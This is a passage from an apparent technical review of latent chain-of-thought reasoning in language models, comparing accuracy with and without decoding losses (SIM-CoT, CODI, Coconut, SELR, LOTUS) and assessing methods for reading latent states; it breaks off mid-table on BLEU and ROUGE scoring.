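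Chen and colleagues' clearest sign that training misses better solutions comes from an optimizer change unrelated to decoding. The optimizer keeps a running average of past gradients, and they tried clearing it each time the schedule replaced another written step. Accuracy was 31.2% with clearing and 24.7% without it, although the model, data and loss were the same. The run without clearing had at least 6.5 points to gain without giving anything up, and a decoding loss might have recovered some of them.

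### The collapse of latent states

The most dramatic example of a poor solution comes from Wei and colleagues, who developed SIM-CoT after watching Coconut fail. They trained Coconut on GPT-2 with more and more latent states. Accuracy generally rose up to four, then fell to 12.5% at five, below the 19.1% that GPT-2 scored with no reasoning at all. (Each "latent" in their Coconut setup is a pair of vectors, so five probably means ten passes through the loop.)

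Vocabulary projection showed that the failed model's states had mostly lost the operators. Their top tokens were nearly all numbers, whereas those in a working model also included operators such as + and −. If the states encode 30 and 40 but not the plus sign, the model lacks the information it needs to choose between adding and multiplying.

The failed states had also become nearly identical. Wei and colleagues measured the average distance between every pair of states:

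mean distance = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ |zᵢ − zⱼ|

They also measured how far the states were, on average, from the center of the model's token embeddings.

| Run with five latents | Mean distance between states | Distance from the center of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Failed Coconut run | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| Normal Coconut run | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| With SIM-CoT's decoding loss | 32.81 | 29.80 |

(The repeated 28.34 is in the original and may be a copying error.)

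A decoding loss penalizes this kind of collapse. If Carmen's three states were identical, SIM-CoT's decoder would have to give the same probabilities for all three steps. At best, it could give each equation a probability of 1/3, so the summed decoding loss could never fall below 3 × log 3, or about 3.3. Any difference that lets the decoder tell the states apart can lower the loss, even a small one, since the decoder can learn to amplify it.

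Wei and colleagues blame the collapse on the lack of supervision for individual steps. But the normal run in their table also had five latents and no decoding loss, and its states were well separated. Coconut therefore doesn't always collapse at five latents, and the decoding loss may work mainly by making collapse less likely. The distances also don't show whether the states' similarity caused the low accuracy or whether both came from the same underlying failure.

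*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) later compared Coconut's states across twenty problems and found that they converged to nearly the same points after two steps. This collapse is different from the one Wei and colleagues measured and arguably worse, because a state that is the same for every question holds no information about the question, and the answer has to come from somewhere else. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports both kinds of collapse in three models that reason about images, though one of them, LVR, kept some of its states partly distinct.

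### A decoding loss can leave the answer unchanged

Chen and colleagues also added the decoder to the model trained on the answer alone, without a Coconut-style schedule. Accuracy was 18.2%, essentially the same as without it. The decoding loss gave every state its own training signal, but nothing made the model use those states when it answered.

Their explanation is that the states held enough information for the decoder to recover the steps, but the model didn't use the states to produce its answer. Another of their results fits this explanation poorly. When they froze several models and trained one shared decoder on the states of all of them, it recovered little from this model's states. Perhaps only the decoder trained with this model could decode its states, or perhaps the states never held the steps very well.

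The schedule seems to matter because it makes the later text depend on the latent states. Once these states have replaced 10×3=30, for example, a state that holds the 30 helps the model predict 30+40=70. A decoding loss can then improve states that training already pushes the model to use. Still, a schedule may not be essential. Zhao and colleagues gained about one point on GSM8k by adding the whole-chain loss to SELR's simplest procedure, which has no stages.

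### When a trade-off binds

The two goals conflict only when neither can improve without worsening the other. In the toy model, this is true only on the line between a and b. If a is at (0, 0), b is at (1, 0), and training has stalled at (0.5, 2), both losses are 4.25. Moving to (0.5, 0) would cut both to 0.25. Even training on the decoding loss alone would end at b and cut the answer loss to 1.

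Research on training one network for several tasks offers a way to look for conflict during training. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) defines two gradients as conflicting when their dot product is negative, which means they point more than 90 degrees apart. Suppose the two losses are x² + y² and (x − 1)² + y². Their gradients conflict at (0.5, 0.3) but not at (0.5, 2). Yet moving from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.5, 0) would lower both losses from 0.34 to 0.25, so conflicting gradients don't prove that one loss can fall only if the other rises.

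Chen and colleagues say that the gradients conflicted when they added the decoder to answer-only training. Their evidence is that the combined gradient was smaller than before. Conflict would have this effect, but the size of the combined gradient doesn't show whether the two gradients point in opposing directions. Their dot product would be a better test.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposes removing from each of two conflicting gradients the part that opposes the other. In the toy model, this can reduce interference and help a state reach the line between a and b, but it can't make a and b the same point. On the line, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the method removes both completely and training stops.

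Studies of written solutions show that accuracy and readability can improve together even when there is a trade-off between them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get grade-school math problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them. The researchers then rewarded correct solutions that a smaller model could check. Accuracy and readability rose together over several rounds, but the final model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. They call this gap a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the final model and 80% for the one trained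 only for correctness.

If a latent reasoning model trained with a decoding loss is more accurate than a weak baseline, such as a collapsed Coconut run, the result shows only that the baseline had room to improve. To show that decodability doesn't reduce accuracy, researchers would have to compare the model with the most accurate latent model that anyone can train without a decoding loss.

The size of the legibility tax is uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues also trained the same model to write convincing wrong solutions, which they suggest may have lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee repeated a version of the experiment with Llama 2 7B. A model trained only for correctness scored 57.0%, and one trained for both correctness and legibility scored 22.3%. They point out that the second model had no chance to reason before writing its checkable solution, which may explain much of the gap.

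Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by keeping the 57.0% model fixed and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing its answers. Together, the two models scored 56.9%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. For latent reasoning, the closest equivalent is a decoder like Heima's, which avoids the conflict but can't improve the states.

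## Does requiring decodability raise or lower answer accuracy?

In most published comparisons, a latent reasoning model is more accurate with a decoding loss than without one, but the big gains are over weak baselines. Compared with the best available version of CODI, the model with the decoding loss gained about half a point on arithmetic and did slightly worse on one set of commonsense questions. The evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, tested mostly on short problems.

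### SIM-CoT with and without its decoder

In the broadest comparison, Wei and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI on GSM8k-Aug, each with and without SIM-CoT's decoding loss. Both versions of each method use the same amount of computation on a test problem.

| Method and model | Without decoding loss | With decoding loss | Change in points | Change in problems, out of 1,319 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
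| Coconut, GPT-2 | 36.6% | 44.8% | +8.2 | 108 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 42.2% | +9.0 | 119 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | +0.6 | 8 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7% | 56.1% | +3.4 | 45 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.8% | 62.3% | +1.5 | 20 |
| CODI, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.0 | 40 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases, but some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. Suppose b problems are solved only by the model with the decoding loss and c only by the model without it. On a test of n problems, the gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. If b + c is a fifth of the test, or 264 of 1,319 problems, the standard error is about 1.2 points. A gain below about 2.5 points could then easily come from the choice of test problems. The CODI gains at 1B and 8B are larger than that, but those on GPT-2 and at 3B aren't.

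This calculation doesn't account for the differences in accuracy that come from training the same method with different random seeds. Wei and colleagues report a single figure per setting, with no error bars.

They also tested the models on three other sets of arithmetic problems: SVAMP, which has easy problems with at most two operations; MultiArith, which has problems with several operations; and GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into the GSM8k test problems. With Coconut on Llama 1B, the decoding loss raised MultiArith from 63.3% to 87.7% but SVAMP only from 43.7% to 43.9%. With CODI, no change on any of these sets exceeded 1.6 points, although ten of the twelve were increases. (The paper's introduction puts the gain over CODI on GPT-2 at 4.3 points. That number matches the average gain over Coconut on the three extra sets, and the results table shows 0.6 for CODI on GSM8k.)

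A decoding loss can also lower accuracy. When Wei and colleagues attached a 3B or 8B decoder to the 1B model, its accuracy was about 50%, compared with 52.7% without a decoder.

### How good is CODI without the loss?

The 3.4-point gain on Llama 1B is measured against a baseline of 52.7%, but Shen and colleagues' own CODI model reached 55.6% with the same base model and training data. They also reached 43.7% on GPT-2, which is higher than Wei and colleagues reached even with the decoding loss.

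Cui and colleagues have since tested the released CODI and SIM-CoT models. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) also tested them in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, a study of whether monitors can detect that a model relied on a hint. *Sep-Latent* reports another pair of figures that match neither the released models' results nor Wei and colleagues' table, so they probably come from separate training runs.

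| Source | Model | CODI | CODI with decoding loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | +0.6 |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-2 | 43.59% | 42.23% | −1.36 |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7% | 56.1% | +3.4 |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.57% | 56.03% | +0.46 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 56.1% | +0.6 |
| *Sep-Latent* | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.7% | 52.3% | +1.6 |

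The retests on Llama 1B agree because they used the same released models. They confirm that both developers reported their own model's accuracy correctly. The disagreement comes from the CODI model that Wei and colleagues trained themselves, which scored 2.9 points below the original even though they say they strictly followed its published settings.

Wei and colleagues' comparison may be fairer, since they trained both versions themselves and the original CODI model may have come from a lucky run. Or their CODI model may have trained poorly, in which case the decoding loss mostly made up for a problem that better training would have avoided. Either way, two runs of nominally the same recipe differed by almost as much as the claimed gain, and neither group published repeated CODI runs that would show how common such differences are.

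The sign of the difference isn't stable either. When Cui and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each problem and took the most common one, the order in the table reversed on both GPT-2 and Llama 1B. The model with the decoding loss scored higher on GPT-2, 43.21% to 42.23%, and negligibly lower on Llama 1B, 55.50% to 55.57%.

The most reasonable estimate for CODI at these two sizes is an accuracy change between a small loss and a three-point gain, and the released models suggest roughly zero. The evidence is weaker at 3B and 8B because no retest went above 1B.

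### How good is Coconut without the loss?

The gains over Coconut are much larger, and the 3.7 points that Chen and colleagues gained by adding a decoder are evidence that the effect is positive. But Coconut's reported baseline accuracy varies between papers even more than CODI's. On Llama 3.2 1B, Zhao and colleagues got 30.8% when they retrained Coconut with the original code, Wei and colleagues report 33.2%, and Cui and colleagues report 37.0%. *LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) lists 45.3%, which is higher than the 42.2% that Wei and colleagues reached with the decoding loss.

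Cui and colleagues also improved Coconut without adding a decoding loss. A Coconut model tends to forget what it learned in earlier stages of training, so their version keeps mixing in examples from those stages, with larger shares for later stages. In the fourth and last stage, examples from stages one to four appear in the ratio 1:2:3:4. GPT-2's accuracy rose from 34.1% to 41.1%.

So a better training schedule can produce most of the improvement that SIM-CoT brings to Coconut on GPT-2. Combining the two might still improve accuracy further, since the schedule preserves earlier skills and SIM-CoT's decoding loss gives each latent state a target. Training a model with both would show whether the decoding loss still helps when the schedule limits forgetting.

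### SELR with and without its decoding loss

SELR gives a cleaner comparison in one respect, because removing the decoding loss doesn't also remove a second network. Zhao and colleagues trained the single-stage version on Llama 3.2 1B twice, once with both the answer loss and the whole-chain decoding loss, and once with the answer loss alone.

| Test | Answer loss only | Both losses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
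| GSM8k | 33.97% | 35.03% | +1.06 |
| SVAMP | 40.33% | 46.33% | +6.00 |
| GSM-Hard | 7.73% | 8.04% | +0.31 |
| MultiArith | 64.44% | 70.00% | +5.56 |

The decoding loss raised accuracy on every test, but the larger percentage gains were on the smaller tests. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 300 problems for SVAMP and 180 for MultiArith, which would make the gains 18 and 10 problems. The GSM8k gain is 14 problems out of 1,319.

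In the two-stage version, removing the single-step loss from the first stage lowered accuracy on GSM8k from 42.46% to 37.98% but raised it on SVAMP from 49.67% to 52.67%. The second stage still used the whole-chain loss, so this experiment tests the timing and form of the decoding loss more than its presence.

A more serious limitation is that SELR is weak at arithmetic. Its best GSM8k score is 13 points below that of CODI, which uses the same base model and training data but has no decoding loss. Zhao and colleagues left CODI out of their comparison because it offers no way to explain its states, which is reasonable given their focus on explanation. But a comparison of accuracy needs to include CODI, because beating SELR's own answer-only version doesn't show that a decodable model can match the best model without a decoding loss. The decoding loss probably isn't the cause of SELR's lower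 score, since SIM-CoT also uses one and reaches 56%.

The results on images are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and trained it on LLaVA-CoT-100k. These are the scores for the single-stage version:

| Benchmark | Original model | Answer loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 54.27% | 56.27% | 57.27% |
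| MMBench | 76.70% | 76.63% | 76.32% |
| MM-Vet | 44.36% | 36.38% | 41.88% |
| MathVista | 62.40% | 61.50% | 65.10% |
| AI2D | 78.01% | 78.30% | 78.95% |
| HallusionBench | 61.41% | 59.94% | 62.78% |
| Average | 62.86% | 61.50% | 63.72% |

The decoding loss raised the average by 2.2 points. Only 0.9 points of that are a gain over the original model, because training on the answer alone had made the model worse. MM-Vet accounts for about two-fifths of the total gain, and it is also the benchmark where latent reasoning lowered the score most. Zhao and colleagues attribute that drop to questions that need several steps of reasoning or a long written response. Without MM-Vet, the decoding loss still adds 1.6 points on average.

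Both two-stage versions also beat answer-only training, with averages of 63.47% and 63.31%. The gains are less likely to be due to chance because all three versions show similar ones, though Zhao and colleagues give no error bars for any of them.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 67.65%, compared with 67.54% for the original. There was no answer-only version at that size, so we can't tell what the decoding loss contributed. Their test on a second image dataset, VisualWebInstruct-Verified, also lacked an answer-only version. In that test, SELR averaged 59.84% and training on written reasoning averaged 48.42%, both below the 62.86% that the original 3B model scored on the same benchmarks before this training.

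### When the written steps don't help

The decoding loss was associated with lower accuracy on commonsense questions. Ferreira and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.2 1B on ECQA, a set of five-option questions with human-written explanations. They kept the facts that supported the right answer and treated each sentence as a reasoning step. For example, one question is what a person with a lot on their plate from opening a business would have a lot of. The steps leading to the answer, "stress", are that stress comes from having many things on one's plate and that new businesses bring stressful problems.

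| Training | Accuracy on ECQA |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 68.3% |
| CODI | 66.4% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT's decoding loss | 64.4% |
| Written reasoning | 62.9% |

Accuracy falls as training ties the model more closely to the written explanations, perhaps because they are a poor guide to the answer. Many different explanations could support the answer "stress", and with only 7,598 training questions, learning to produce one particular wording may interfere with learning to answer. On GSM8k-Aug, by contrast, writing out the equations improves accuracy a great deal.

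The two-point drop from CODI to SIM-CoT is about 44 questions out of 2,194, which could be due to chance for a single pair of models. Ferreira and colleagues later trained each model further on a mixture that included hints, using three random seeds. On questions without hints, CODI then scored 65.8 ± 0.3% and SIM-CoT 63.4 ± 2.1%. The gap persisted, but it was about the size of SIM-CoT's spread. On GSM8k, CODI scored 54.4 ± 0.1% and SIM-CoT 54.5 ± 0.5% after the same procedure, so the small advantage of the decoding loss disappeared. The seeds affect only the extra training, so these spreads probably understate how much accuracy would vary if all the training were repeated.

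On ECQA, the model seems to have lost a little accuracy after the extra training without its states becoming readable. Ferreira and colleagues found that the decoder's output had collapsed into uninformative phrases beginning with "People". The ECQA result therefore doesn't show that making states readable lowers accuracy either.

The SIM-CoT paper doesn't give its loss weights, but Ferreira and colleagues list 1 for the answer loss, 1 for the decoding loss and 20 for CODI's matching term at the colon. They credit their arithmetic settings to Wei and colleagues, and they used the same weights on ECQA. A smaller weight on the decoding loss might have lowered accuracy less on ECQA, but they report only one setting.

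Cui and colleagues found almost no difference between CODI and SIM-CoT on the logic puzzles of ProsQA. Both scored 100% with Llama 1B, and with GPT-2, CODI scored 80.8% and SIM-CoT scored 80.6%. Most of these models did about as well with their latent steps removed, so changing what those steps contain was unlikely to affect the answers.

### What giving up written text costs

A decodable latent model can be less accurate than one that writes its reasoning even if the decoding loss does not reduce accuracy. The gap between them combines the drop from reasoning in latent states with the change, up or down, from adding the decoding loss. In Wei and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, written reasoning scored 71.7%, CODI 61.1%, and CODI with the decoding loss 64.1%. Switching from written reasoning to CODI therefore lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, and adding the decoding loss raised it by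 3.0.

The size of the remaining gap depends on whose written-reasoning model SIM-CoT is compared with. The last column below uses written-reasoning scores from Cui and colleagues for the two smaller models and from Solgi and colleagues for the two larger ones.

| Model | Lead of written reasoning over CODI (Wei and colleagues) | Lead over CODI with decoding loss (Wei and colleagues) | Lead over CODI with decoding loss (other groups) |
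|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 7.6 | 12.5 |

Wei et al. describe SIM-CoT as comparable to written reasoning on Llama 1B, where written reasoning scored 58.4% in their runs. Shen et al., Cui et al. and Ferreira et al. each got between 61.6% and 61.9% for written reasoning on this model, so SIM-CoT probably trails it by closer to six points than two.

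On GPT-2, Coconut with SIM-CoT reached 44.8% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for written reasoning. Wei and colleagues call this the first time a trained latent method has beaten written reasoning. Shen and colleagues report 44.1% for written reasoning, which would reduce the lead to 0.7 points, or nine problems.

Wei and colleagues also found that their 8B latent model beat written reasoning on SVAMP, 79.4% to 73.1%, and nearly matched it on GSM-Hard, 16.3% to 16.5%. CODI had already scored 78.1% on SVAMP without the decoding loss, so most of that lead did not come from the loss. Solgi and colleagues' written-reasoning model scored much higher than Wei and colleagues', with 81.0% on SVAMP and 34.3% on GSM-Hard. Compared with that model, the latent model is slightly behind on SVAMP and solves fewer than half as many GSM-Hard problems.

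SELR is much further behind written reasoning. In Zhao and colleagues' runs on GSM8k, written reasoning scored 64.06% and two-stage SELR scored 42.46%, a gap of almost 22 points. For single-stage SELR, the gap is 29 points with the decoding loss and 30 without it, so nearly all of that gap comes from the switch to latent states and the way SELR trains them.

On images, the switch did not lower overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 61.25% when trained to write out its reasoning, below both SELR and the original model. Zhao and colleagues think the dataset's rigid three-part format hurts the model on simple questions that it would normally answer in a few words.

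### Six latent states against six text tokens

Zhao and colleagues argue that the 22-point gap on GSM8k reflects how much reasoning each model does, and that latent reasoning is no worse in quality. By their count, the text model writes over 150 tokens per question, while SELR uses six latent states. To equalize the number of reasoning steps, they stopped the text model after six tokens and made it answer.

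| Method | GSM8k | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, full length | 64.06% | 66.67% | 15.85% | 98.33% |
| Written reasoning, cut to six tokens | 10.31% | 50.67% | 2.43% | 50.00% |
| SELR, six latent states | 42.46% | 49.67% | 9.78% | 81.67% |

Latent states score four times as high as text on GSM8k, but the test is unfair to text. In Carmen's problem, six tokens only fit 10×3=30 and the 5 that begins the next step. The model then has to multiply 5 by 8 and add 30 without writing anything, although in training it answered only after a complete solution. The last result in that solution was usually the answer itself, so training did little to teach the model to finish a calculation without writing it out.

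Other results suggest that this mismatch causes most of the collapse. When Zhao and colleagues also made the text model answer without reasoning, it appears to have scored 6.29%. (Two rows in the table have the same label, but according to the text, one of them is for zero tokens.) Models of the same size that are trained to answer immediately do far better, scoring 25.5% in Ferreira and colleagues' runs and 33.0% in Chen and colleagues'. Since a model can reach 33% with no reasoning tokens, 10% is a poor estimate of the accuracy possible with six. Compared with these models, SELR's six states add between 9 and 17 points, rather than the 32 suggested by the truncation test.

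On SVAMP, by contrast, the shortened text model did slightly better than SELR, which supports the same conclusion. SVAMP problems need only 1.2 steps on average, so six tokens often hold the whole solution.

The figure of 150 tokens is also puzzling, because Wei and colleagues counted 25 tokens per problem for Llama 1B trained on the bare equations of GSM8k-Aug. A count of 150 would be more typical of solutions in full sentences. At 25 tokens, written reasoning uses about four times as many steps as SELR, a much smaller difference than 150 tokens would imply.

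The budget also doesn't explain why SELR trails other latent models. CODI also uses six states and scores about 55%, and in short training runs, giving SELR more than six states didn't improve its accuracy on GSM8k. To test text more fairly, one could train a model from the start to write at most six tokens before answering. It could then learn to write down the most useful intermediate result and do the rest internally, as a latent model has to.

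### Stronger latent models and harder problems

Some latent methods without a decoder now score well above SIM-CoT. LoRi, introduced by Solgi and colleagues, records the hidden states of a model that writes out its reasoning, over the whole solution. It then compresses these states and the latent model's states into fewer dimensions, and trains the latent model so that the two sets have a similar mean and pattern of variation. No state has to match a particular step. LoRi scored 70.0% on GSM8k with Llama 3.2 3B and 79.3% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 62.3% and 64.1% for SIM-CoT.

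These results show that latent states can be guided without a decoding loss, and perhaps guided better. They don't show that a decoding loss lowers accuracy, because the two methods differ in many other ways. It's also unclear how much of LoRi's reasoning is latent. Its objective includes a loss on the student's written output, and Solgi and colleagues say they want to preserve the student's ability to write step-by-step solutions. If the model writes some steps at test time, part of its accuracy comes from text. Adding a decoding loss to LoRi would test more directly whether requiring decodability lowers the accuracy of a strong latent model.

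*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) provides the best evidence that decodable states can be accurate. Its model, LOTUS, sets aside a block of latent positions for each reasoning step and passes all the blocks through the network together several times. A decoding loss then trains each position to predict one token of the written step through the model's ordinary output layer. With Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8k and scored higher on average across the other arithmetic tests. Its reasoning phase was 2.5 times faster than writing the steps out.

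Fan and colleagues report that LOTUS needed both the repeated passes and the token-by-token supervision, so a strict decoding loss was part of what made latent reasoning competitive with text at 3B. LOTUS uses many more latent positions than SIM-CoT does, one for each token of a step, and its latent states are close to a written solution produced in parallel. Decodability and accuracy are compatible in that format, but the result may not carry over to methods that pack a whole step into one or two vectors.

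The evidence on harder problems is weak. GSM-Hard differs from GSM8k only in the size of its numbers, and SVAMP and MultiArith are easier than GSM8k. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Its experiments on MATH cover written reasoning, CODI, CoLaR and a new method called PMPS, but not SIM-CoT. They also keep each solution as continuous text, so adding SIM-CoT's loss would first require dividing the solutions into steps.

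## How is decodability measured, and how much does training for it add?

Latent states can be quite readable without training for decodability. Coconut and CODI models have no decoding loss, yet a simple search recovers a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems they answer correctly. SELR trains for decodability, and its decoded text scores somewhat higher than that of Heima, which doesn't. But those scores come from questions about images and use different measures. No one seems to have compared the two approaches on the same task with the same model, so it's unclear how much the training adds.

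### What a list of words can show

Anyone who uses vocabulary projection has to choose how many of the top-ranked tokens to examine. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined the top ten. On a typical problem, those ten tokens held at least 90% of the probability in three of their four models. In the fourth, CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, it took the top 5,000 to reach the same share, so the top ten describe that model's states much less completely.

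For Carmen's problem, the lists from Coconut on GPT-2 include every number in the written solution:

| Position | First place | Third place | Tenth place | Numbers from the solution, with rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | answer marker | 10 | 30 | 3 (2nd), 10 (3rd) |
| State 2 | 30 | 20 | 300 | 30 (1st) |
| State 3 | end-of-text marker | whereas | plus | none |
| State 4 | answer marker | 8 | 20 | 5 (2nd), 8 (3rd) |
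| State 5 | 40 | 44 | 4 | 40 (1st) |
| State 6 | answer marker | end-of-text marker | 332 | 30 (2nd) |
| Output after state 6 | 70 | 74 | 370 | 70 (1st) |

The "plus" in tenth place at state 3 looks like the missing addition sign, but this position may just tend to produce connecting words. Its list for a different problem, about a girl's allowance, included "whereas" and "because". Someone who already knows the solution will often find something among sixty tokens that seems to fit, so it is important to have a fixed rule for what counts as a match.

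Projection also shows only single tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe, for example, had to let a 5 stand for 0.5. It will miss any information that a state holds in a form that doesn't align with a token in the output layer.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, averaged the latent states that roughly correspond to each written step. The top projected token matched the step 38% of the time, and they say only that this is better than random. They also fitted a linear map from these averages to a model's hidden states at the end of each written step. The map raised the cosine similarity by 0.61. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

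Chang and colleagues describe this as reconstructing the textual steps, but the map outputs a hidden state, not text. The map could also score well while using little information from the latent states. If the hidden states at the ends of steps are all similar, always predicting their average will give a high cosine similarity. Comparing the map with that constant prediction would be more informative than comparing it with no map.

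### Searching for a whole solution

To test for complete solutions, Dilgren and Wiegreffe worked backwards from the answer:

1. Check that the correct answer is in the top ten at the position where the model writes its answer. This is automatic when the model is right.
2. Take the numbers that go into the last step, which are 30 and 40 for Carmen, and look for them in the top ten of earlier states.
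3. For each of these, look earlier still for the numbers that produce it, such as the 10 and 3 that give 30.
4. Count the solution as recovered only if every step turns up.

The search ignores operators because the states rarely project to them. It accepts any of several valid solutions, with a median of five per problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran two versions of the search on 1,194 test problems. The strict version required every number to appear in the states, while the looser one took the numbers in the question as given.

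| Search | Coconut, GPT-2 | Coconut on Llama 1B and both CODI models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, strict | 65% | 8–17% |
| Correct answers, question numbers given | 93% | 65–71% |

(For Coconut on GPT-2, the strict figure is 54% if only the original written solution counts.)

The other three models mostly store results, not the numbers that go into them. One problem asks how much Terry, who eats two yogurts a day, spends on them over 30 days at four for $5. In CODI on GPT-2, the top token is 60 (the number of yogurts) at the first state and 15 (the number of packs) at the third. The model can look up the original numbers in the question itself, so the looser search seems reasonable.

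These rates cover only the problems each model answered correctly. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 401 of the 1,194 correctly, so its 93% rate amounts to about 31% of all the problems. CODI on Llama 1B answered 683 correctly, so its 65–71% rate amounts to at least 37% of all the problems. The CODI model therefore gave more answers that were both correct and readable, despite its lower recovery rate.

The looser search is also easy to pass on short problems. For a two-step problem, only one intermediate result has to appear anywhere in six lists of ten tokens. Recovery falls as solutions get longer, from 99% at two steps to 38% at five for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2.

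Some decline is inevitable, because a five-step problem typically has four intermediate results and all of them must be found. If each were found independently 99% of the time, all four would be found 96% of the time. At 85% each, the figure would be 52%. The actual declines are much steeper, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute them to the models' limited capacity for longer solutions. The high recovery rates may therefore not hold for reasoning that takes dozens of steps.

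The search also misses some solutions that appear to be there. In one problem, the model seems to have added 36, 46 and 40 in one step, while every listed solution added them in two. In another, the written solution has 30/100 but the state projects to 30. In a third, the result 21 is missing from the lists, although 210 and 2100 appear. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their recovery rates are a lower bound, but coincidental matches would push the rates up.

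### How much of the recovery could be chance?

As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched instead for five solutions of the same length from other problems. They found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time, even when they took the question's numbers as given.

This shows that the lists don't contain almost everything, but it isn't a close match for the real test. A solution borrowed from another problem usually ends in a different answer, so it should usually fail at step 1, which the real solution passes automatically. Its inputs also seldom appear in the question, so the looser rule helps it much less. A closer control would be a wrong solution that uses the question's own numbers and ends in the right answer. For Carmen, that could be 10×8=80, then 80−10=70. If the states contained 80 about as often as 30 and 40, the recovery rate would mean little.

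When the model was wrong, the looser search recovered a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time, compared with 65% to 93% when it was right. Much of this gap comes from step 1, because the correct answer was in the top ten for only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers. Among the wrong answers that passed step 1, these ranges imply a recovery rate somewhere between 43% and 77%, which overlaps with the rate for correct answers in three of the four models.

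The allowance problem shows how this can happen. Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. The correct solution is 5×8=40, then 100−40=60. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140, apparently because it added 40 instead of subtracting it. Its states contained 40 and 100, and 60 ranked sixth at the answer. The search ignores operators, so it counted the correct solution as recovered.

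### Checking a step by changing the question

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built a method that, unlike the backward search, doesn't need a known solution. It takes the highest-scoring whole number at each state as the result of a step, then lists the combinations of two or three available numbers that could produce it. To choose among them, it changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the state's top number changes as it would under the proposed step.

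In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have 10 times fewer than the total given out, and the question asks for that total. The third state of CODI on Llama 1B projects to 17, which could come from 22−5 or, by coincidence, from 5+22−10.

| Change to the question | Prediction from 5+22−10 | Prediction from 22−5 | Top number at the third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
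| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The method tests each candidate with three of the changes in the table. The wrong candidate was tested with the first three and passed only one test. The right candidate was tested with the first, second and fourth and passed all three tests. The method then links the steps into a full solution, which here is 22−5=17, 22+17=39 and 39×10=390.

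For Coconut on GPT-2, the method verified a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three tests. This fell to 84% when each step had to pass two tests and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most trustworthy because a wrong step can pass one test, as happened in Ali's problem. Verification rates were up to 62 percentage points lower when the model's answer was wrong. Coconut's rates were up to 49 points lower on Llama 1B than on GPT-2, while CODI's differed by at most 8 points between the two base models.

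This is stronger evidence than the backward search gives, because a 17 that appeared by accident would be unlikely to change to 16 when the 5 changes to 6. Proving that the model used the 17 to reach its answer still requires a causal test.

The method works on a narrow set of problems. Every number has to be a single token and different from the others, which left 460 of the 1,319 test problems. The steps also have to use a small, known set of operations, and each needs at least one input that traces back to the question. Logic puzzles in which each step comes out true or false would be difficult, because many steps share the same result. The method would not apply to image captions, which have no such steps.

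### Scoring decoded sentences

When a decoder writes sentences, researchers usually compare them with a reference text. Heima and SELR report four automatic scores. BLEU-4 counts how many of the decoded text's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and words with the same stem. BERTScore compares vectors that a separate language model computes for the words in context, so it gives some credit for paraphrase.

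None of these scores tests whether a step is correct. Suppose the reference is Carmen's last step, 30+40=70, and each number or sign counts as one word:

| Decoded step | Correct? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
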